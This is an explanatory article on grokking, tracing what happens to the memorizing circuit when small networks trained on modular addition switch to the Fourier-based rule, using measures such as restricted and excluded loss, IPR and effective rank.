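# What happens to the memorizing circuit when a neural network groks

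## Grokking and the two solutions inside one network

Grokking is a delay in how some neural networks learn. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights in small steps until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Performance on examples outside that set usually improves at about the same time. A network that groks fits its training examples perfectly but keeps getting unseen examples wrong for a long time, then starts getting them right without any new data. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022 and named it after "grok", a word for deep understanding that Robert Heinlein coined in a novel.

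A common explanation of grokking is that the network finds two solutions to the same training set. One stores the examples, and the other computes the rule behind them. Both exist in the same weights for a while, but the second eventually dominates the network's output. What happens to the stored examples is less clear. To find out, researchers need a task simple enough that they can say exactly what each solution would output.

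### Modular addition

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 11, 5 + 9 gives 3, because 14 is 3 more than 11. The usual notation is 5 + 9 mod 11 = 3. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clock, where the modulus is 12 and five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

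Each of the two numbers can take 11 values, so the whole task fits in a table of 121 cells. The experimenter trains the network on a random selection of cells and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 is closer to 6 than to 10. It can learn about the order of the numbers only from the training cells.

Real experiments use larger primes, often 97 or 113. With modulus 113, the table has 12,769 cells, and a training set of 30 percent leaves almost 9,000 for the test. Researchers can check every one of these, so test accuracy is exact rather than estimated from a sample. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) gives this convenience as a reason for using the task. A more important reason here, from Liu and Lu's *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), is that unseen examples in realistic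 tasks share surface patterns with the training data, so a high test score may reflect shortcuts. With modular addition, researchers know both the rule and how trained networks carry it out (by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles). Work on grokking has therefore stayed with this simple task, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still treats it as a central task for analyzing how small networks work internally.

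### The first report

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables for a dozen operations. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights. The tasks included addition mod 97, but the best-known run used division mod 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy came close to 100 percent in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100 percent only near step 1,000,000. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time to reach high test accuracy divided by the time to reach high training accuracy, which in this run is around a thousand.

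Networks took longer to generalize when they had less training data. On another table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, when Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30 percent of the cells, removing a further 1 percent of the data added 40 to 50 percent to the median time. Training can also end with memorization. On one operation, a complicated polynomial, the network memorized its training cells but found no pattern in the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from.

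Other groups soon saw the delay on modular addition itself. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer that had perfect training accuracy but only 10 percent test accuracy after 1,000 steps, and perfect accuracy on both after 20,000. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the addition table for modulus 113. It fitted the training pairs early and reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the others after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Much of the later work on the memorizing solution builds on this network.

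*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) covers nine tasks, and in all 179 runs that grokked, the network had memorized its training set first. The paper warns that any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore change before grokking, so an earlier change is weak evidence that the quantity is related to the rule.

### Logits, loss and weight decay

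Why does anything change after training accuracy has reached 100 percent? The answer lies in what training optimizes, which is not accuracy.

For each input, the network produces one raw score per possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction. With modulus 11 there are eleven logits for every pair. Accuracy registers only whether the right answer came top. Training instead lowers a quantity called the loss, which also depends on how far ahead the right answer is. The usual version, cross-entropy loss, turns the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer *c*:

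loss = −log( e^(logit of *c*) / sum of e^(logit) over all answers )

If the correct answer has logit 5 and the ten others have logit 0, the correct answer gets a probability of about 94 percent and the loss is 0.065. Doubling all the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.0005. However large the logits grow, the loss never reaches zero, so training still pushes the weights to change even when training accuracy is perfect. Nanda and colleagues point out that people often wrongly describe grokking as learning that continues after the loss has hit zero.

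The easiest way to get larger logits is to make the weights larger, and weight decay pushes the other way. It is a pressure that keeps shrinking every weight unless the loss holds it up. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + α · ½ · (parameter norm)²

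The parameter norm is the overall size of the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the decay. Decay shrinks a weight toward zero unless the weight helps lower the cross-entropy loss, in which case it settles where the decay and the loss gradient balance.

Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped generalization more than anything else they tried, more than halving the data a network needed compared with most of the alternatives. But they deliberately left it out of their famous million-step run to show how late generalization can start. In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, networks never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. An explanation based on weight decay therefore may not cover every case of grokking.

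The amount of weight decay matters too. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler puzzle, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized. With more they grokked, with more still they learned the rule right away, and at very high settings they learned nothing. The amount of training data has a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30 to 50 percent of the table, immediate generalization from 60 percent up, and no generalization within 40,000 epochs at 10 or 20 percent. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds comparable regimes for network size and connects them to training time, with grokking appearing where memorizing takes less time than generalizing.

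### One network, two circuits

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into outputs. The memorizing circuit reproduces the training labels one by one, and the generalizing circuit computes the rule behind them. Circuits can share neurons, so they aren't necessarily separate parts of the network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the same computation for modular addition can be concentrated in a small part of a network or spread over nearly all of it, depending on the training method.

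How can one network contain two solutions? The simplest picture comes from a toy model that Varma and colleagues built, in which each circuit is a lookup table and the network adds up their logits:

logits = *w*_G · (generalizing circuit's logits) + *w*_M · (memorizing circuit's logits)

The two numbers *w*_G and *w*_M are the strengths of the generalizing and memorizing circuits, and training adjusts them. If 5 + 9 is a training pair, both tables raise the logit for 3. If it is a test pair, the generalizing table raises the logit for 3, the memorizing table raises another logit, such as the one for 8, and the stronger circuit determines the prediction. Varma and colleagues use this to check that their ingredients are enough to produce grokking, and they say explicitly that it does not describe a real network. Real circuits are learned mechanisms that may share weights, and their contributions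 may not simply add.

Researchers find out what a part of a real network does by ablating it, which means removing it, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing what changes. Nanda and colleagues ablated a connection that lets information bypass the layer of neurons in their transformer. Accuracy did not change, so they could leave that connection out of their account of how the network adds. Ablation can also remove a pattern that runs through many neurons, which is important when two circuits overlap.

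### Three kinds of answer

What happens to the memorizing circuit is closer to three questions than one, because the circuit produces correct answers on training pairs, arbitrary answers on unseen pairs, and answers to exceptions. There is no reason to assume that all three change in the same way when the network groks. The pair (5, 9) with modulus 11 can illustrate each of them.

If (5, 9) is in the training set with its correct label, 3, the memorizing circuit and the rule both give 3, so the output doesn't show which circuit produced it. Control over this cell could pass entirely from one circuit to the other without changing the answer, and only looking inside the network would reveal the switch.

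If (5, 9) is a test pair, the memorizing circuit still gives an answer, because the network produces eleven logits for any pair it receives. But the circuit was never trained on a label for that pair, so its answer is a by-product of how it happened to store other cells.

In their toy model, Varma and colleagues assume that a memorizing circuit's answers on new inputs are confident and wrong. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) provides evidence from real networks. Attri and Guth gave a set of photographs random labels from ten classes and trained 20 networks on it, each from a different random starting point. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on, and across starting points, a new image was equally likely to get any of the ten labels. These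 networks had no rule to find, so the result describes memorization on its own. A memorizing circuit that shares its weights with a rule could behave somewhat differently.

A network trained on modular addition can appear to generalize while it is still memorizing. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on three quarters of the table for modulus 23, and its test accuracy was already about 70 percent at the end of the memorization stage. The network adds its representations of the two inputs before doing anything else, so it cannot distinguish 5 + 9 from 9 + 5, and a label for one serves for both. It got every answer wrong on test pairs whose mirror image was also missing from the training set. (There were only a few dozen such pairs, and random guessing would have got one or two right, so this is consistent with arbitrary answers.)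 In networks of this type, a pair counts as unseen only if its mirror image is unseen too. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their own toy model by treating the two orders as a single example.

Finally, say that (5, 9) is in the training set with the label 7. This label is an exception to the rule, so the network can reproduce it only by memorizing it. A clean addition table has no exceptions, so researchers have to plant them. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaces a fraction of the training labels with random ones, for example 35 percent in a training set that covers half the table. A few of those random labels would have been correct by chance. Liu and Lu, who use modulus 113 and also train on half the table, avoid this by drawing only from the wrong answers, and they make as many as 80 percent of the labels wrong. Both groups test the network on correctly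 labeled pairs, so they can measure how well it learns the rule separately from how well it memorizes the exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) applies the same method to language models, planting a small share of wrong labels in four-digit addition problems.

Training affects each of these answers differently. A correct answer on a training pair keeps the loss low, but either circuit can supply it. An arbitrary answer on an unseen pair has no effect on the loss, which is computed only on training pairs, so the loss does not directly preserve or remove it. Losing an exception raises the loss, and the generalizing circuit cannot supply it, yet weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that store it. A network could plausibly drop its arbitrary answers and keep its exceptions, lose both, or stop using its stored answers on ordinary training pairs while still storing them. Each kind of answer therefore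 has to be examined separately, and the test accuracy curve that made grokking famous covers only the unseen pairs.

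## How the two circuits are measured separately

Both circuits give the same answer on training pairs, so to see how much each contributes, researchers have to remove part of the output and know which circuit that part came from. They can do this for modular addition because in 2023 Nanda and colleagues analyzed a trained network's weights and determined how the generalizing circuit works. The measures below all build on that description.

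### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to 10 are spaced evenly around a circle, the number *a* is *a*/11 of a full turn from the start. Adding two numbers mod 11 then means adding their angles. For example, 5 + 9 gives 14/11 of a turn. A full turn returns to the start, so this ends at the same point as 3/11 of a turn, and 3 is the correct answer mod 11.

The numbers can also go around the circle several times. At frequency *k*, with modulus *P*, the number *a* sits at the angle ω*a*, where ω = 2π*k*/*P*. A network can store that position as two values, the cosine and the sine of the angle. The algorithm then has three steps:

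1. The embedding, the part of the network that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, converts *a* and *b* into cos(ω*a*), sin(ω*a*), cos(ω*b*) and sin(ω*b*).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values and combines the products:
   cos(ω(*a*+*b*)) = cos(ω*a*)·cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)·sin(ω*b*)
   sin(ω(*a*+*b*)) = sin(ω*a*)·cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*)·sin(ω*b*)
3. The last weights compute a score for each candidate answer *c*:
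   cos(ω(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(ω(*a*+*b*))·cos(ω*c*) + sin(ω(*a*+*b*))·sin(ω*c*)

If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of the modulus, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. With a prime modulus, the cosine is less than 1 for every other candidate.

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. For 5 + 9 mod 11 at frequency 1, the answer 3 scores 1 and its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.84. At frequency 3, those neighbors score −0.14. Adding the two waves gives 2 for the right answer and no more than 0.70 for any other, because the waves peak together only at the right answer.

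The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, with modulus 113, does this using four attention heads (the components that bring the two inputs together) and 512 neurons. There are 56 different frequencies, because *k* and 113 − *k* give the same cosine. The network uses five of them, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, nearly as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. With all five waves weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

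Several tests support this account of what the network computes. The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95 percent of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 · 10⁻⁸, so the discarded part had been slightly hurting performance. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights, used the same algorithm with different key frequencies, three or four in each network.

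In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* took this account as established and checked it on networks for modulus 31, which has 15 frequencies. Networks trained in the standard way needed 6.7 input frequencies on average to recover 95 percent of their test accuracy. Networks trained with another learning rule, which spreads the computation more widely, needed 9.3, well over half of those available. Methods that tell the circuits apart by frequency work best when the generalizing circuit uses only a few frequencies.

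### Restricted and excluded loss

For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs of inputs form a 113-by-113 table. A Fourier transform rewrites that table as a sum of 12,769 wave patterns, only 20 of which belong to the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this decomposition to define two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly during training and show progress before it appears in the accuracy.

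Restricted loss is the network's loss after every pattern except the key frequencies and a constant is set to zero. It estimates how well the network would do with the generalizing circuit alone. Excluded loss is the loss after only the key frequencies are set to zero. Nanda and colleagues calculate it on the training pairs because a memorizing circuit has the right answers only for those pairs.

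Memorization should survive the second operation because a stored answer is an isolated spike in the table, unrelated to the cells around it. The Fourier transform of a single spike contains every frequency in equal amounts, so deleting a few hardly changes it. For example, suppose a pure lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 1 on each training pair and gives 0 everywhere else, with 30 percent of the pairs in the training set. Deleting five frequencies lowers the right answer's logit on a training pair from 1 to about 0.97, whereas it removes the entire output of a circuit built from those five frequencies.

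A low excluded loss is therefore good evidence that the network can answer its training pairs without the rule, but a high one is harder to interpret. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.7. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the four additional networks after training, the loss was between 6.5 and 11. The remaining outputs favored wrong answers, which the absence of a memorizing circuit wouldn't explain on its own. Once excluded loss is above 4.7, a further rise can't be due to the network losing more stored answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore gives an incomplete description when it says the experiment measures how the network performs when it relies solely on memorization.

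Both measures require the key frequencies, which differ from one network to the next. Nanda and colleagues trained the network to the end, identified the frequencies its final weights used, and then calculated the two losses for earlier stages. The measures can therefore show how a network came to grok, but they can't be calculated during a first run. An alternative that doesn't require the key frequencies is to calculate a separate excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest, which Nanda and colleagues report gives broadly similar curves. This still depends on knowing that the network stores the rule as frequencies, and for most tasks nobody has that kind of knowledge. The 2026 progress measures from He and colleagues were also based on an analysis of networks they had already trained.

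Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, which needs no list of key frequencies. Economists use it to describe how unequally a population shares its income. Here the "incomes" are the strengths of the frequencies in a set of weights, sorted from the smallest, *x*₁, to the largest, *x*ₙ:

Gini = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) · *x*ᵢ / ( *n* · Σ *x*ᵢ )

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a single frequency dominates. In one-layer networks for modulus 113 that trained with weight decay and generalized, the embedding scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Those networks scored only 0.19 to 0.26 but got over 99 percent of test pairs right. A low Gini coefficient therefore doesn't show that a network is memorizing, though a high one is a sign that it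 uses the Fourier algorithm with a few dominant frequencies.

### Beyond modular addition

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended these measures to other operations, including one from the first grokking report that combines rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and the order in which they are combined matters. Swapping two objects and then rotating all five gives a different result from rotating first and then swapping. Angles on a circle can't represent this, because adding angles gives the same result in either order.

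Matrices can. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each rearrangement *a*, in such a way that multiplying two matrices matches combining two rearrangements:

ρ(*a*) · ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*)

The networks learn such matrices and score each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*a*) · ρ(*b*) · ρ(*c*)⁻¹. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when *c* is the right answer. In modular addition, ρ(*a*) is a rotation by the angle ω*a*, and the trace is 2·cos(ω(*a*+*b*−*c*)). The Fourier algorithm is a special case of the general one, which uses a few key representations in place of the key frequencies.

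Chughtai and colleagues' main network has a single layer of 128 neurons and no attention. It used two key representations, one with 1-by-1 matrices and one with 4-by-4 matrices, for a total of 17 matrix entries. To measure restricted loss, they kept only the 17 corresponding directions in the neurons' activity, and to measure excluded loss, they removed those directions. They state that this method assumes memorization has no preferred directions in that layer. The assumption matters more here than in the original version because the 17 directions make up 13 percent of the layer, while Nanda and colleagues deleted under 0.2 percent of the wave patterns.

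Chughtai and colleagues tested the measures on seven operations, with four networks of each of two types. Removing the key representations always ruined performance, raising the average loss to at least 5.9. Keeping only the key representations had mixed results. In the networks without attention, it lowered the average loss on five operations but raised it on the two modular addition operations, from 0.000016 to 0.007 with modulus 113. A network with a loss of 0.007 still gives right answers with high confidence, but this version of restricted loss is a rougher estimate of the generalizing circuit's performance on modular addition, the task for which Nanda and colleagues devised the measure.

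### Memorization as the remainder

Restricted and excluded loss show how well a network does without one part of its output. To compare the strength of the two circuits, Varma and colleagues split the logits themselves, using a method they took from Chughtai and colleagues. They put the logits for every pair and every candidate answer into one long list, **Z**. For each of the 56 frequencies they made a list of the same length with the entries cos(ω(*a*+*b*−*c*)), scaled to length 1, which can be written **Ẑ**ₖ. The split is then:

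trigonometric part = Σ (**Z** · **Ẑ**ₖ) **Ẑ**ₖ, summed over all 56 frequencies

memorizing part = **Z** − trigonometric part

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the amount of each wave in the logits. The sum runs over all the frequencies, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance which ones the network will use. Varma and colleagues measure each circuit's strength by the logit that its part gives to the correct answer.

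Varma and colleagues use a makeshift definition of the memorizing part because, they say, they don't understand the algorithm behind memorization and so can't isolate it directly. No one has reverse-engineered the memorizing circuit as Nanda and colleagues did the generalizing one. Varma and colleagues instead assume that only two families of circuits matter to the loss and assign everything non-trigonometric to memorization. They also note that there are at least two ways of memorizing the table, one that gives *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* the same answer and one that doesn't, but their definition doesn't separate the two.

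The remainder also contains things that aren't memorization. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the key representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits after grokking, and deleting the rest left the loss unchanged. For the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, they accounted for only about half, even though the networks had generalized almost perfectly. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the gap to the neurons, which can only approximate multiplication and so produce by-products that reach the logits. The effect is smaller in modular addition, where the key representations accounted for over 90 percent of the variance in every run. Still, a small remainder in a grokked network could be a by-product of the rule and contain no stored answers.

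On training pairs the error goes the other way. Both circuits raise the correct logit there, so the trigonometric part includes some of the memorizing circuit's output. Varma and colleagues warn that their measure will tend to overstate the generalizing circuit and understate the memorizing one. The lookup table from earlier, which contains no rule, shows how large the effect can be. Projecting it onto the trigonometric lists amounts to averaging its logits over all cells with the same value of *a* + *b* − *c*. For the right answer this value is always zero (mod 113), and the logit is 1 on the 30 percent of pairs in the training set and 0 on the others, so the average is 0.3. The split therefore assigns a correct logit of about 0.3 to a generalizing circuit that doesn't exist, even on pairs the table doesn't store. The memorizing part gets 0.7 on training pairs and −0.3 on test pairs.

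Something similar may happen in real networks. In runs that stalled at middling test accuracy, Varma and colleagues saw large negative values for the memorizing circuit's correct logit on training pairs. Taken literally, these values would mean that the circuit lowers the logits of the answers it stored. They think the overlap probably caused them. Excluded loss is much less prone to this problem because it removes five frequencies, while the split removes all 56.

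Another weakness is that the measure uses only the correct answer's logit, while the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. In one run Varma and colleagues examined, the memorizing part's logit for the correct answer had already dropped to about zero while the test loss was still falling. They suspect that the memorizing circuit was still raising the logits of wrong answers on the test pairs, which the measure can't detect. They used the split mostly for early exploration and some supplementary results, and it doesn't seem able to support much more.

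### Scoring single neurons

The measures described so far divide up the output or a whole layer. Doshi and colleagues instead looked at individual neurons, in networks they trained on addition tables with deliberately wrong labels. Their basic network has a single layer of 500 neurons and no attention, and is trained on addition modulo 97. Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: one for the first input, one for the second, and one for the candidate answers.

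Andrey Gromov, one of the group, had already found a formula for weights that solve the task in this kind of network. The three lists are cosine waves with the same frequency. The neuron adds the values for its two inputs and squares the sum, and squaring *x* + *y* produces the product *xy* needed for step 2 of the algorithm. Squaring also produces unwanted terms, but each is shifted by a random amount in each neuron, so they cancel in a wide layer. Only the term cos(ω(*a*+*b*−*c*)) has no shift, so it adds up across neurons.

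A generalizing neuron should therefore have periodic weights. The inverse participation ratio (IPR), which Doshi and colleagues borrowed from physics, measures how periodic they are. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the Fourier components of one list of weights, then:

IPR = Σ |*u*ᵢ|⁴ / ( Σ |*u*ᵢ|² )²

The score ranges from 1/*p*, when all *p* components are equally strong, to 1, when a single component holds all the strength. Here *p* is the modulus, so for *p* = 97 the minimum is about 0.01. A perfect wave can score as low as 0.5, because its strength may be split evenly between two components of the same frequency. Doshi and colleagues average the scores of a neuron's three lists to get one number per neuron.

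In networks that had both learned the rule and memorized the wrong labels, the IPR scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. A low score shows only that a neuron's weights lack periodicity, which would also be true of random, untrained weights. To test whether the low-scoring neurons did the memorizing, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons in order of their scores and found that the low-scoring ones held the wrong labels. This gives IPR an advantage over the remainder of the logits, because only memorization can produce the wrong labels.

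IPR works best when each neuron belongs mainly to one circuit. A neuron that serves both gets an intermediate score, which doesn't show how much it contributes to each. The score also doesn't measure how much influence a neuron has. Doshi and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization, an added layer that rescales each neuron's output, kept their low-scoring neurons but scaled them down, so the scores looked much the same even though the memorizing neurons had less influence.

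## What the measurements show during the handover

Nanda and colleagues first applied restricted and excluded loss to their main network, the one-layer transformer for addition mod 113. They divided its training into three phases: memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Not much changes after epoch 14,000.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
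|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | low and flat | low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss (without the key frequencies) | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss (key frequencies only) | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient of the weights | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorization, the network improves on its training pairs without depending on the five key frequencies. Restricted loss stays high, so those frequencies alone don't yet give the right answers. In four more runs from different starting weights, memorization also ended around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

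Circuit formation lasts 8,000 epochs without a visible change in accuracy. The network keeps answering its training pairs correctly, but its excluded loss, the loss on those pairs after the key frequencies are removed, rises. The network therefore comes to rely on the generalizing circuit for the training inputs during this phase. When Nanda and colleagues fitted the five cosine waves to the logits at successive points in training, the size of each wave grew smoothly while the sum of the squared weights fell. Excluded loss never rose in a run without weight decay, which didn't grok, so long training alone doesn't cause the handover in this set-up.

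Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the wrong scores on unseen inputs disappear. Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy with only the key frequencies left in the logits, and this filtered accuracy rose before the network's normal test accuracy. The rule could already give the correct answer for unseen pairs, but the rest of the output outweighed it.

Training accuracy can stay flat while test accuracy jumps, as in this example with invented numbers. The problem is again 5 + 9 mod 11, whose answer is 3, and the logits of the two circuits are assumed to add. At first the memorizing circuit gives its favored answer a logit of 6 and the generalizing circuit gives the right answer a logit of 2. Later they give 1 and 7. If (5, 9) is a training pair, both circuits favor 3, and its total logit is 8 both times. The accuracy and loss on this pair don't change, although the generalizing circuit's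 share of the total grows from a quarter to seven eighths. If (5, 9) is a test pair and the memorizing circuit favors 8, the network first answers 8, with a lead of 4, and later answers 3, with a lead of 6.

In this example the test answer flips as soon as the rule has the larger logit. A real network with modulus 113 has 112 possible wrong answers, and the rule's logit has to exceed the highest stray score among them. The loss holds stray scores down only on training pairs, which may partly explain why unseen pairs lag so far behind.

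### How early the rule takes over the training pairs

Varma and colleagues tracked the logit each circuit produced for the correct answer in a randomly picked run on the same task. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect, the parameter norm was at its maximum, and the test loss had risen. Until step 1,500, the training loss kept falling quickly, and both circuits' logits grew even though the norm was shrinking. Varma and colleagues suggest that training may have been removing weights that did nothing useful.

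In the same period, the generalizing circuit's logit overtook the memorizing circuit's. The test loss started to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. As in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the rule became the stronger influence on the training pairs long before it helped on the others. (Both groups use the whole training set at every step, so a step is the same as an epoch.)

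The generalizing circuit probably overtook the memorizing circuit later than the measurement suggests, because the method counts some of the memorizing circuit's output as the generalizing circuit's. If the memorizing circuit worked like the pure lookup table described earlier, the two measured logits would be equal when the generalizing circuit's true logit was only 40 percent of the memorizing circuit's. The gap between the takeover and the first improvement on unseen pairs could therefore be much shorter than 2,000 steps.

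After about step 4,000, even the generalizing circuit's logit declined, while the test loss kept improving. This supports the researchers' suspicion that stray scores on unseen pairs were still shrinking.

It takes many runs to show how regular this order is. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 transformers of the same design on addition mod 97, and 29 of them grokked. Every network had fitted its training pairs by step 250, but test accuracy reached 95 percent anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. They aligned the runs at that 95 percent mark. On average, restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before the mark, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it.

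This supports part of the three-phase account, since the rule forms before the other change finishes. But excluded loss passed its halfway point when test accuracy was already around 60 percent, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' main run it rose while test loss was still flat.

Mehendale and Chopra interpret the rise in excluded loss as the removal of memorizing components. Removal can't explain most of the rise, because most of it took place above 4.6, the loss for a uniform guess among 97 possible answers. The average excluded loss was already 4.8 at 3,000 steps before the 95 percent mark, when test accuracy was only 16 percent, and it later reached 16.6. Some stored answers may still have survived, because a few pairs with very high losses can raise the average a lot. Even so, these figures suggest that the network came to depend on the rule for the training pairs before it got most of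 the unseen pairs right, which is closer to the original order than the halfway points imply.

### Neurons that grow and neurons that fade

These measurements all divide up the logits, but in a simpler task the handover is visible in individual neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 values, each either 1 or −1. The label is the product of the values at the same three positions in every string, and the network has to find those positions. They ran the experiment five times with different data and starting weights.

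At each point in training, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons in order, starting with the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest group that still made all the same predictions as the full network. Before the jump in test accuracy, this group was large. Afterward it had six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. A simple solution uses eight neurons, one for each combination of the three values, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six.

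They then followed the final group back through training. Until shortly before the jump, its neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Then their norm grew rapidly, while that of the others slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew slightly at first and then died out. The pattern was the same with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant values instead of three.

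Merrill and colleagues chose the neurons in the group by their size at the end of training, so these neurons must have grown at some point. The timing is more informative. The group began to reproduce the full network's test predictions at the jump, while the remaining neurons became worse at doing so. This supports the idea that two mechanisms compete, with one fading as the other takes over.

In the grokked modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a single key frequency, so the generalizing circuit took up most of the layer. The parity-task finding that a few neurons come to dominate while the rest fade therefore doesn't describe grokking in general.

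A network can also learn the rule in parts. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases when a network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, but the phases partly overlapped, and excluded loss kept rising during cleanup. The network learned its 1-by-1 representation at around epoch 250 and its 4-by-4 representation only at around epoch 50,000. The 1-by-1 representation encodes whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible answers but doesn't distinguish among the remaining 60.

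Removing the 1-by-1 representation from the trained network's logits raised the loss to only 0.0006, while removing the 4-by-4 one raised it to 7.23. So the network had learned a small part of the rule near the start of training, long before the most important part. In another run, the network learned two representations far enough apart in time that it grokked in two steps. Circuit formation is a single phase in the main run on modular addition, but a network that needs several components may go through something like it more than once.

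### Fewer directions after grokking

If cleanup removes a mechanism, the weights should become simpler in some way that doesn't depend on knowing the key frequencies. Mehendale and Chopra tested this with the effective rank of the weight matrices. A matrix acts along a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total strength that belongs to direction *i*, then:

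effective rank = e^( −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ )

A matrix with ten equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of 10. If one direction holds nearly all the strength, the effective rank is close to 1.

Random starting weights spread over all directions, and weight decay shrinks them regardless of what the network learns. With Mehendale and Chopra's settings, only 2 percent of their original size remains by step 4,000, so the comparison starts there. From that step to the end of training, the effective rank of the weights leading into the neurons fell by about 60 percent in the networks that grokked. In seven networks that memorized their training pairs and never grokked, it fell by only 15 to 23 percent.

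Six of those seven controls had weaker weight decay, which could itself leave more directions in place. The seventh had the same weight decay as the grokking networks, and its effective rank fell by 15 percent. Mehendale and Chopra also compared networks at the same training step, counting the directions that carried 99 percent of the squared strength. At step 10,000, networks that had already reached 95 percent test accuracy had 43 such directions on average. Those that would reach it later had 77, and the network that never did had 84. This comparison makes it unlikely that longer training alone caused the drop, though it relies on a single control network.

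The effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent, whether the network reached that mark early or late. Mehendale and Chopra defined this measure of the lag on 15 networks and then found nearly the same lag in 15 new ones. The drop in rank usually began while test accuracy was rising, but about 63 percent of it came after the 95 percent mark, so cleanup in the weights continues after test accuracy has almost stopped changing.

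A smaller effective rank doesn't prove the network has stopped using the lost directions, so Mehendale and Chopra also deleted the weakest directions and checked how much the outputs changed. 3,000 steps before the 95 percent mark, they had to keep 27 to 53 directions per matrix to hold the outputs within 10 percent of their original values. At the mark, 11 to 17 were enough. The lost directions may have belonged to the memorizing circuit, but the evidence for that is mostly timing, because counting directions doesn't show what each one did.

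Mehendale and Chopra tested whether the narrowing causes the improvement by limiting the rank of some matrices from the start of training. They compared these networks with controls that had the same construction but no limit, because the construction alone changes how long grokking takes. Limiting the weights into the neurons to 32 directions left the average timing almost unchanged, and tighter limits made grokking less reliable. With limits on the embedding, 15 of 20 networks failed to grok. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their evidence is convincing for low rank in general. But a limit that applies from the first step also constrains the growth of the generalizing circuit, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the memorizing components were removed after the network had learned the rule.

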